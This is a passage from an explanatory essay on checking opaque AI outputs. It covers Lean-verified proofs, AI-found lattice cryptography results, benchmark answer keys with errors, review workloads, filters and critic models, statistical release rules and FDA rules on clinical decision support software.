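They then conjectured that twice the signature σ is never far from the slope, with a margin that depends on the knot's volume:

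|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂.

Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The mathematicians generated about 36,000 unusual knots specifically to break the conjecture, and some of them did. They added another geometric measurement, the injectivity radius r, and proved that for some constant c, every hyperbolic knot (the type they were studying) satisfies

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³.

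Nothing in the proof depends on the network, so someone who distrusts neural networks can check it like any other proof.

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argued that the network played a small part in this. He divided the project into eleven steps and counted only two that used machine learning. He thought conventional statistics would probably have found the same three measurements, given about a dozen to choose from and nearly three million examples. The network also didn't show why those three mattered. In Li's terms, it helped with attention by narrowing down where to look, and the mathematicians had to supply the comprehension.

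Davis gave the network more credit for the paper's other result, on symmetric groups. The inputs were graphs with up to 362,880 points, far too large to examine by eye. Saliency marked a type of connection that the mathematicians had not expected to be important. Thinking about why it was important led them to a new way of splitting up the graphs and a theorem based on it.

### Suggestions that someone else justifies

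In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses the knot theorem to argue that opacity often does no harm in science. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream, an experiment that confirms it is just as good evidence as it would be otherwise. Duede argues that an opaque model can supply ideas in the same way, and that its opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat its output as a finding in its own right.

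Duede's other example is a network that researchers trained to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers then looked for known physical quantities that matched the network's predictions. They found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that explained nearly all of the variation in those predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant. Duede concludes that the improved theory is supported by physics and by its own predictions, so it doesn't matter whether the network represents those quantities internally.

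The knot example supports this argument better than the earthquake example, because a proof is valid whatever led to the conjecture. In the earthquake example, the researchers chose the three physical quantities because they matched the network. If the network had learned a quirk of the earthquake records, the quantities might reproduce that quirk and look successful on the same records. Testing the quantities on earthquakes not used in training would give a more independent justification.

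Opacity can also affect which ideas people pursue. Davies and colleagues point out that a network's failure to predict anything doesn't prove that there is no pattern, since the pattern may be too complicated for that network to learn. Mathematicians would test a false suggestion, but if they abandon a line of research because the network failed, they never get to the point of checking the idea.

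Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published encryption methods and related systems. Models can generate many possible attacks, but almost none pass an exact test, and working out which are real takes most of the work. The agents therefore had to return each candidate with a concrete demonstration and the code to reproduce it. One demonstration was a pair of readable messages for which a signature system computes the same digest, a short code that should differ between messages. Anyone can compute both digests and see that they match, without knowing how the agent found the messages. A researcher still has to decide whether a demonstration amounts to a break in the system.

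### Proofs that software can check

An opaque model can also supply the justification itself if it writes a proof that software can check. The most widely discussed tool for this is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains a formal statement of a theorem and a proof in which every step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results. A relatively small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and regardless of how they came up with it.

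People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret Lean-checked proofs, gives an incorrect Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about "every number greater than 5 and less than 3", since there are no such numbers.

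Checking the statement can be a large job. AI has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Xena, the definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and nobody has claimed to have carefully checked all of the most complicated definitions. Anthropic avoided this problem with its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by using a program to confirm that the proof's statement matches the one in Lean's standard library, which human experts had already checked.

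A paper's main result may be unchecked even if the paper comes with Lean code. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered everything, so only readers who assumed it did would be misled.

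The formal proof may also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. A correct formal statement with a checked proof establishes the theorem, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether it is true. But it doesn't establish that the written argument is valid, which matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from it or reuse part of it.

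Statements also need to be checked more than once. Guu (2026) warns in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* that later changes to a library can alter what its theorems mean while all the proofs still pass. If people build on definitions nobody has reviewed, they may lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on. The kernel is also software, and Lean's has had a bug that affected its reliability.

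### The lattice-cryptography results

In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that AI discovered in lattice cryptography, which protects data using mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. The most important result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which have a regular pattern that makes encryption more efficient. The US cryptography standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use these lattices, so the result raised the question of whether the standards were still safe.

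Lean could check the proofs, but not whether the formal statements matched the claims in the papers or what the theorem meant for encryption in use. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that a correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches every published claim, and links to a file on "departures" in Anthropic's repository.

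The theorem is about how the attack's running time grows with n, a measure of the size of each structured part of the lattice. For a fixed number of parts, the time is at most about n raised to a multiple of log n, which eventually grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. But "eventually" may be far away. Suppose an older attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n to the power 20 × log₂ n. (These formulas are invented for the example.)

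| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps |

The new attack is faster when n is 4,096 but far too slow to be practical when n is 256. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase security by adding parts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against these standards than the best earlier attacks do. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advised organizations that already use the standards to do nothing for now.

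A reader could accept every step of the proof and still draw the wrong conclusion about whether their messages are safe. The cryptographers' estimate is also easier to overturn than the theorem, because they expect researchers to improve the attack. They used AI models to help optimize the attack and calculate the computing resources it requires, so the estimate also relied partly on opaque models.

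### When there is no proof and nothing to read

Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, although eye doctors don't know of a visible difference that would let them do the same. A heat map might highlight the optic nerve or the blood vessels, but a doctor who looks there sees nothing unusual. This is an extreme comprehension difference, because the doctor has no interpretation of her own to compare with the model's. The task resembles those that Fok and Weld thought explanations could not make verifiable.

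A doctor can usually check a prediction of a patient's sex against the medical record. The same kind of model is more useful for predicting something she doesn't already know, and then she needs other ways to check it.

**A second measurement.** If a model infers from a retinal photograph that a patient has a blood disorder, a blood test can confirm it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have the disorder, and the model flags 18 of them along with 98 healthy patients. About 16% of the 116 flagged patients are then ill. If all 116 take a blood test that detects 95% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people, about 90% of those who test positive will have the disorder, provided that the two tests make unrelated errors. In Duede's terms, the model's inference is a hypothesis and the blood test justifies it. But if the hospital tests only the flagged patients, it will not find the two the model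 missed. A random sample of 100 of the other 884 patients would include neither of them about 79% of the time.

A model can flag a later outcome that people can compare with its prediction, such as whether a patient has a heart attack within five years. The outcome comes too late to help with the original decision, and that decision may change the outcome. If the doctor prescribes a drug because of the prediction and the patient stays healthy, either the prediction was wrong or the drug worked. Doctors could avoid this ambiguity by recording predictions without acting on them, but that would be unethical if they already had good reason to believe the predictions.

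**A new experiment.** Researchers can photograph the same eyes with another camera, or cover part of the image, and see whether the predictions change. This can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as differences between two clinics' equipment. Researchers can also test whether the predictions help patients by showing them to a randomly chosen group of doctors and comparing patient outcomes with those of the other doctors. Such a trial can justify using the model as a general policy even if nobody learns how it works, much as doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work.

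If none of these is available in time, the doctor can check the model's **track record**, meaning how often it has been right in similar cases. Duede accepts that high accuracy on new data supports a model's outputs, but argues that this support falls short of what most scientific disciplines require. A track record also applies only to cases like those tested. The first knot conjecture had an excellent record on several large datasets but failed on knots that mathematicians built to disprove it. A hospital could test a retinal model on rare eye diseases, images from unusual cameras and patients from other countries before relying on its average score.

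Like the lender who looks only at track records, a doctor who knows only that a model is accurate has no reason to overrule it for a particular patient. The model can still make its track record more relevant by flagging its past accuracy on patients of the same age. It can also flag a blood test that would show whether its inference is correct, which is more useful to the doctor than a highlighted region she can't interpret.

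### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these checks compare the model with something people trust more, which is sometimes a human expert's answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which specialists supplied along with the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers adapted the questions so that the answers were hard-to-guess numbers, which let them grade the agents without judging their reasoning.

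With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. Several of these answers seemed wrong at first because they didn't match the specialists' solutions. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in those solutions. Astra's answers all matched the specialists' corrected solutions.

What a mismatch means therefore depends on how good the model is. Suppose the experts' solutions are wrong 5% of the time, errors are independent, and two wrong answers never match. The results for 1,000 problems would be:

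| Model's true accuracy | Mismatches with the experts | Mismatches where the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 40 (17%) |
| 98% | 69 | 49 (71%) |

Marking every mismatch as an error would usually be right for the weaker model but wrong for the stronger one, whose measured accuracy would be 93.1% instead of 98%. Training the stronger model on the same solutions would also penalize it for 49 correct answers.

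An expert's solution is still valuable evidence. If an expert and a model independently arrive at the same long number, the match is unlikely to be an accident. When they disagree, someone needs to find the step where the calculations diverge, or solve the problem a third way. Finding the error may not require following the whole calculation. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related paper instead of the data given in the question. A reviewer could catch that by comparing the model's inputs with the question, if the model lists them.

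If the expert and the model make the same mistake, rechecking only the mismatches won't catch it, because their answers agree. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A benchmark's designers could look for these mistakes by having another specialist, who hasn't seen either answer, solve a random sample of the problems on which the expert and the model agreed.

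## How can human review work when outputs outnumber reviewers?

Reviewers can make little use of good evidence if they have no time to look at it. In several fields, AI now helps people produce work faster than other people can check it. The clearest measurements come from software, where programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a shared program.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers may therefore be writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.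 This doesn't prove that they miss more errors, because automated tools may now remove many small faults before a person looks.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began helping to write code, and 22% said it had become easier. Thirty-five percent said that at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted.

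Scientific conferences face a similar surge. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. AAAI tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Few employers could expand their reviewing staff that much.

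The evidence on office work is weaker and comes mostly from surveys. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes a 2025 survey of "workslop", polished AI-generated work with problems that someone else has to find. About 40% of it passed between colleagues of equal rank, and 18% went from staff to their managers. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI help improved people's preparation from a case file but didn't reduce the effort they felt. People who received a complete AI analysis at the start reported the most effort, because they had to read the analysis as well as the file.

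### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, who studies automated decision support at Georgia Tech, calls the time and mental energy people spend checking AI output the "verification burden". In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), she connects it to a problem that the engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which a machine takes over the practical decisions while a person remains responsible for the result. The person verifies the output to try to regain control of work they didn't do.

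Feigh argues that checking is hard partly because it has no obvious end. Someone writing a summary of a lease generally knows when it is finished, but someone checking the summary doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. A reviewer who finds an error also has to correct it and check the correction. Finding nothing can feel like wasted time, so people may become less careful when the model is usually right. In a related problem, airport screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones.

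People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial that Feigh cites, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but a company still can't rely on its staff's impressions to measure the burden. Feigh doesn't claim that checking always cancels out the time saved. *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the question open. The 44 software practitioners surveyed reported both time savings and extra effort spent on prompting, checking and correcting.

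The workload can also drive away the most capable reviewers. Tate and Yang (2026), in *Like drinking from a firehose*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, their replacements may be junior staff who trust AI-generated work more and approve it quickly. Reviewers would then catch fewer errors in the same number of reviews.

### Fifty hours of checking

Suppose a property company's model answers 10,000 questions about leases every day and gets 200 wrong. Each check takes three minutes, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong answers they see. Reviewing everything takes 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 full-time employees, and still leaves 60 errors. The table compares this with three ways to use only 50 hours of review a day. All the numbers are invented.

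| Plan | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything for three minutes | 500 | 140 | 60 |
| Check everything for 18 seconds | 50 | 23 | 177 |
| Check a random 1,000 answers | 50 | 14 | 186 |
| Check 1,000 answers that a filter flags | 50 | 126 | 74 |

The result for 18-second checks assumes the search curve Lijo used. On that curve, a reviewer who finds 70% of errors in three minutes finds about 11% in 18 seconds. The true figure could be lower, because 18 seconds may not be long enough to open the lease. This plan also produces a record showing that a person reviewed every answer, which could give the company false confidence.

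A random sample removes few errors because it contains only about 20 of the 200. But it lets the company estimate its error rate. If reviewers find 14 errors in 1,000 answers and are known to catch 70% of errors, the true rate is probably near 2%.

The filter does much better because the 1,000 answers it flags include 180 of the 200 wrong ones. Reviewers catch 126 of these and miss 54, and nobody reviews the 20 that the filter didn't flag. Full review would take 450 more hours to catch 14 more errors, or about 32 hours for each.

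This comparison may understate the filter's benefit. People tend to notice more of the errors when errors are common, and 18% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with only 2% of all answers. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors in the flagged group, 56 errors would remain, fewer than after full review.

Good evidence lets the same reviewers check more answers. If each answer came with a highlighted clause that cut the average check from three minutes to one, reviewers could check 3,000 answers in 50 hours. The company could then lower the filter's threshold. If the 3,000 included 190 of the wrong answers and reviewers still caught 70%, 67 errors would remain, close to the result of full review in a tenth of the time. The highlights would have to help reviewers find errors as well as work faster, and a highlight on the wrong clause would not do both.

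### Where to set the threshold

Researchers call this filtering selective prediction when an answer goes through only if its estimated chance of being right is high enough. Otherwise the system withholds the answer or sends it to a person. Coverage is the share of answers that go through without review, here 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, here 20 in 9,000, or about 0.22%. Raising the threshold usually lowers the risk, but it also lowers coverage and gives reviewers more work.

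Rearranged, the cost rule for a single check gives the threshold. A reviewer should see an answer when its chance of being wrong, p, satisfies

p > c / (d × L).

If a three-minute check costs $3 (c) and catches 70% of errors (d), and an error costs $1,000 (L), the threshold error rate is about 0.43%. The flagged answers average 18%, well above the threshold. The other answers average 0.22%, so reviewing all of them would cost more than it saved. If each error cost $2,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.21%, and reviewing every answer would save slightly more than it cost.

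Stakes vary from answer to answer, so the company should rank answers by expected loss, p × L (the probability that an answer is wrong times the loss if it is), just as a system should rank the evidence for a single answer. If reviewers have time for only 1,000 checks, they should check the top 1,000 answers, even if the next few hundred would also be worth checking.

Selective prediction considers only how reliable the model is. Learning to defer also considers the person, and trains a system to decide which of the two should answer each question. In its simplest form, the system passes a question to the person when

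chance the person is right > chance the model is right.

If a person's time is expensive, the person's advantage must also exceed the cost of that time divided by the loss from an error. The table uses invented probabilities to compare the simple rule with a selective rule on three lease questions. The selective rule accepts the model's answer whenever it is at least 80% likely to be right.

| Question | Model right | Person right | Selective prediction | Learning to defer |
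|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard notice clause | 97% | 92% | Model | Model |
| Badly blurred scan | 60% | 55% | Person | Model |
| Unusual local law | 85% | 97% | Model | Person |

A model's uncertainty is not always a good reason to ask a person, who may be even less likely to know the answer. In the scan example, it makes more sense to ask for a better scan. In the local law example, the model is fairly reliable, but a specialist is better. To tell these cases apart, the system needs records of how often people answered similar questions correctly. Those records go out of date if reviewers change or become tired from seeing only difficult cases.

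Both methods depend on good estimates of p, but a model can be confident in a mistake it makes every time. The cues people use to decide what to check closely can also fail. Developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues used to review code less strictly when they trusted the person who submitted it. One said that every change now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". A developer's good record is less informative when reviewers don't know how closely that developer read the AI's code.

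### When the filter has the same blind spots

The filter in the example catches 90% of the model's errors, which is plausible if the filter has information the model lacked, such as a database of lease amendments. If the company builds the filter from the same model and gives it the same clauses to read, it may miss the same errors.

If the filter still flags 1,000 answers but only 60 of them are wrong, reviewers who spend the same 50 hours and work just as carefully catch 42 errors and miss the other 158. If the flags were no better than chance, the result would match the random sample, with 186 errors left. A filter that flags low-confidence answers could do worse than chance if the model's most confident answers were the most likely to be wrong.

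In the company's records, this failure would look like progress. Reviewers used to reject 126 of the 1,000 flagged answers and now reject only 42, which could also happen if the model had improved. To tell the difference, somebody has to check answers the filter didn't flag.

Reviewing a random sample of 300 of these answers takes 15 hours. With the good filter, 20 of the 9,000 unflagged answers are wrong, and reviewers would find at least one error in the sample about 37% of the time. With the poor filter, 140 are wrong, and they would find at least one about 96% of the time. Several errors in one sample would be a strong warning that the filter is poor. The sample has to include answers that nobody considers suspicious, because the filter might have missed errors in them.

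### A second AI that looks for faults

A critic model describes possible problems in an output for a reviewer to check, whereas a filter may give only a score and leave the reviewer to find the problem. OpenAI's CriticGPT (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) was an early example. It was a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code, partly using bugs that people had inserted and recorded. For naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time.

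CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, while reporting fewer nonexistent ones. Their main contribution was to reject false alarms. False alarms use up review time, so a critic that reports every conceivable fault could leave people with as much work as before.

More recent evidence suggests that people can miss more errors when an AI assistant is wrong. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October 2026 study from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people judged AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. People were right 62.5% of the time without help, and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on which of two AI assistants they used. But when the AI was wrong, the share of errors people caught fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.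 This loss didn't show in the overall scores because the assistants helped in other cases.

The economists Fahn and Li point to evidence that people scrutinize work less after an algorithm has checked it, because careful reading then seems less worthwhile. A company that adds a software critic without changing anything else may therefore get less from its reviewers than it expects. It could hide the critic's report until the reviewer has made a first judgment, though the critic would then save less time.

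At the AAAI conference, a system built on GPT-5 wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. Verma reports that authors and committee members who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful, especially on technical accuracy, but thought they overemphasized minor issues. About one in seven respondents from the committee and its chairs said an AI review had changed their evaluation. The survey can't show whether those changes improved the decisions.

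Using an AI to decide which papers to accept is riskier than using it to comment on them. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers submitted to a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four models recommended accepting nearly all the papers, while GPT-5 and o3 recommended accepting about two-thirds. These models are no longer current. The difference between their acceptance rates and the conference's also doesn't measure how many errors they missed, because a conference may reject sound papers that aren't original enough. But a filter that approves nearly every paper would flag very few for reviewers to examine.

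Allowing reviewers to use AI also seems to make little difference to the outcome. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, randomly assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to either a ban on language models or a policy that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports almost no effect on papers' scores or final decisions, though reviews were 5.5–7% longer under the policy that allowed help. In a later survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, which would make any effect of AI help harder to detect.

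AI has not solved the capacity problem in code review. In Newman's survey, 82% of developers had used AI to review code, and most thought it had improved the quality and speed of their reviews. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with heavy workloads are more likely to turn to AI. More than half said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

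The developers preferred measures that reduce the work before it reaches a reviewer. When asked to choose the two most helpful changes other than AI review, 27% chose having authors check their own work before submitting it, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about what the author intended. Some teams block changes above a certain size. The survey answers are opinions, and nobody has yet measured how many errors such measures prevent. But they shift some of the burden to the person who decided to generate the output, who could otherwise add to the queue without doing any of the checking.

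### When the evidence is strong enough to release an output

Many AI systems write an answer, test it, revise it and test it again. If the test is imperfect, a system that keeps trying will eventually get a wrong answer through, just as a search through enough passages eventually finds false support for a claim. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) propose a rule that accounts for these repeated attempts.

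Their method begins with a collection of wrong answers that earned high scores from the checker. It compares each new answer's score with this collection:

p = (1 + number of these wrong answers that scored at least as high) / (1 + size of the collection).

A small p means that even the most deceptive failures rarely score this well. The method converts each p into a multiplier, which is above 1 for small values and below 1 for large ones. The evidence starts at 1 and is multiplied by the new multiplier after every attempt. The system releases the current answer when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the risk the company will accept. With α = 10%, the evidence must reach 10. If it doesn't reach the threshold within the allowed attempts, the system withholds the answer.

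The rule works like a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, no matter when she stops. Cho and Sun choose the multipliers so that, on a task the system can't reliably solve, the evidence doesn't grow on average. The evidence then has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10.

The rule was tested on programming problems. A small model wrote ten programs for each problem. The checker ran 30 tests, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. For 30 of the problems, the model never produced a correct program, so releasing any of its programs was a mistake.

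| Release rule | Released when no attempt was correct (30 problems) | Released when some attempt was correct (148 problems) | Wrong programs among those 148 problems' releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is confident | 77% | 78% | 12% |
| Test scores are high and stable | 23% | 93% | 3% |
| Cho and Sun's rule, α = 10% | 0% | 77% | 0% |

The rule withheld 64 of the 178 problems, counting both kinds. If people took over all of these, they would handle 36% of the problems, more than half of which the system had solved at some point.

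In one example, a program that passed all 30 visible tests had a p-value of 0.146, because 24 of the 170 wrong programs in the collection had also passed them all. Each such result multiplied the evidence by about 1.56, which was too little to be convincing on its own. After one wrong program and six correct ones, the evidence reached 13.6 and the system released a correct answer.

On another problem, the model wrote ten wrong programs that each passed 29 of the 30 tests. Each program multiplied the evidence by about 1.19, bringing it to 5.5 by the tenth attempt. The system correctly withheld the answer, but partly because it was limited to ten attempts. At the same rate, the evidence would have passed 10 on the fourteenth. The guarantee assumes that, whatever has happened so far, a hopeless task is no more likely to produce a high score than a random draw from the collection. A model that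 keeps repeating the same high-scoring mistake violates this assumption, because its next score is almost certain to be high too.

To use the method on leases, the company would need a checker that scores answers and a collection of wrong answers that the checker had scored too highly. People would have to find those errors first and keep adding to the collection as the model and the leases changed.

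### What a clean sample can rule out

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct answers in a row is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

As a shortcut, the upper limit on the error rate after n checks without an error is about 3/n. This assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 70%, the limit rises to about 1.4%. By the same rule, Cho and Sun's result of no mistaken releases in 30 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

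Small samples are better at detecting widespread problems than rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies, in which independent auditors would choose a piece of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI help. If they couldn't explain the work, the company would have to pause releases that depend on it. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest choosing some audits at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sharp drop in human review. No company has tried the audits yet.

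Random samples offer little protection against rare, severe errors. If one of the property company's 10,000 daily answers would lead it to evict a tenant unlawfully, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. To show with the same confidence that such errors occur less than once in 10,000 answers, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 answers without finding one. That is three days' output and 1,500 hours of work. A low overall error rate isn't reassuring either, because an unlawful eviction counts the same as a misspelled name.

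The company can instead check every answer that might lead to an eviction. If there are 100 a day, this takes five of the 50 hours, so reviewers could spend longer on each. But somebody has to recognize those answers in advance. A routine question about a notice period may not mention eviction, yet if the model misses the schedule at the back of the lease, the company could evict a tenant three months too early. Also sending reviewers every answer about ending a tenancy would catch more of these cases but take more of their time.

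## What do laws and professions require of the evidence and the reviewer?

The property company can largely decide for itself how many answers to check. In medicine, policing and law, rules partly determine this. Most of these rules require a person to review the software's output, but few require anyone to give that person the evidence needed to review it well.

### The US rule on clinical decision support

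Clinical decision support software gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device, the developer may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016, Congress exempted software functions that meet four conditions:

1. The software doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
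2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a published study.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first condition rules out many of the tools that flag evidence in images. Software that marks a suspicious area on a mammogram is a device, even if a radiologist can easily check the mark. The distinction between the first two conditions can be subtle. For example, a single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a wearable monitor is a pattern.

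The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. It is guidance, so developers may satisfy the law in other ways. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that they provide:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, why they matter, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
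- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any inputs that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The FDA also wants the most decision-relevant information to come first, with further detail available, so that clinicians aren't overloaded.

None of this requires a clinician to follow the model's internal workings. The recommendations apply whether or not the software is complex or secret, so an opaque model could qualify. Most of the disclosures help a clinician find supporting evidence or judge the product's track record, but the FDA also seems to want some evidence of what caused the output. One of its examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. The tool fails the fourth condition partly because the clinician can't tell which variables most influenced the suggestion. The developer also hasn't made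 clear which inputs the tool uses, or whether it was tested on cases independent of the 100,000 it was trained on.

### One product through the test

Another of the FDA's examples is a tool that ranks treatments for depression.

| Condition | What the tool does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Uses the diagnosis and demographics in the patient's record | Meets it |
| 2. Medical information | Compares them with outcomes reported in clinical studies | Meets it |
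| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Gives the clinician a ranked list of authorized treatments | Meets it |
| 4. Independent review | States its purpose, users and inputs, but doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient | Fails it |

The tool is therefore a device. The FDA describes a very similar chemotherapy tool that is not a device. The chemotherapy tool identifies the full study reports, explains how the developer selected them and summarizes the strength of each study. It also names the studies that best match the patient, explains the ranking and shows each drug's warnings.

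Suppose the depression tool ranks drug A first for a 78-year-old, but the closest study enrolled nobody over 65. The list doesn't show this age limit, so a doctor needs to be able to open the study to notice it and give the ranking less weight.

The fourth condition is about what the software is meant to make possible, so a developer doesn't have to show that doctors read the studies or that they catch more errors when they do. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. A developer that decides its product meets all four conditions can sell it without the agency reviewing that decision first. The dosing errors in OpenEvidence showed that genuine sources don't guarantee safe advice.

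### Why automation and urgency count against review

When the FDA applies the fourth condition, it considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician must act. It is concerned about automation bias, which gets worse in an emergency because the clinician has less time to consider anything else.

In the FDA's examples, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device rules, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, attributes this difference to the fourth condition. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also fails that condition. A nurse who has to respond within minutes can't read a validation study first, however clear it is. Such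 alarms are still allowed, but they are regulated as devices so that patients don't depend on a bedside check that nobody has time to make.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only citation on automation bias is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. Later experiments, including the one in which wrong advice misled experienced mammogram readers, provide better evidence of the bias, but most didn't isolate the effect of urgency. Another law firm, Covington, points out that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. A forecast for the next 24 hours counts as time-critical and a forecast of death within 90 days of a lung transplant doesn't, but it's unclear where between them the line falls.

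### Did the 2026 guidance loosen the safeguards?

The current guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces. These are the main differences:

| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still fails the third condition, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
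| A risk score for a disease | Makes the software a device | The FDA won't enforce device rules for some scores |
| Account of the method | The logic or methods used | The general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Discussed mainly under the fourth |

The FDA also dropped a warning that people may be more likely to accept a single answer than to choose critically from a list.

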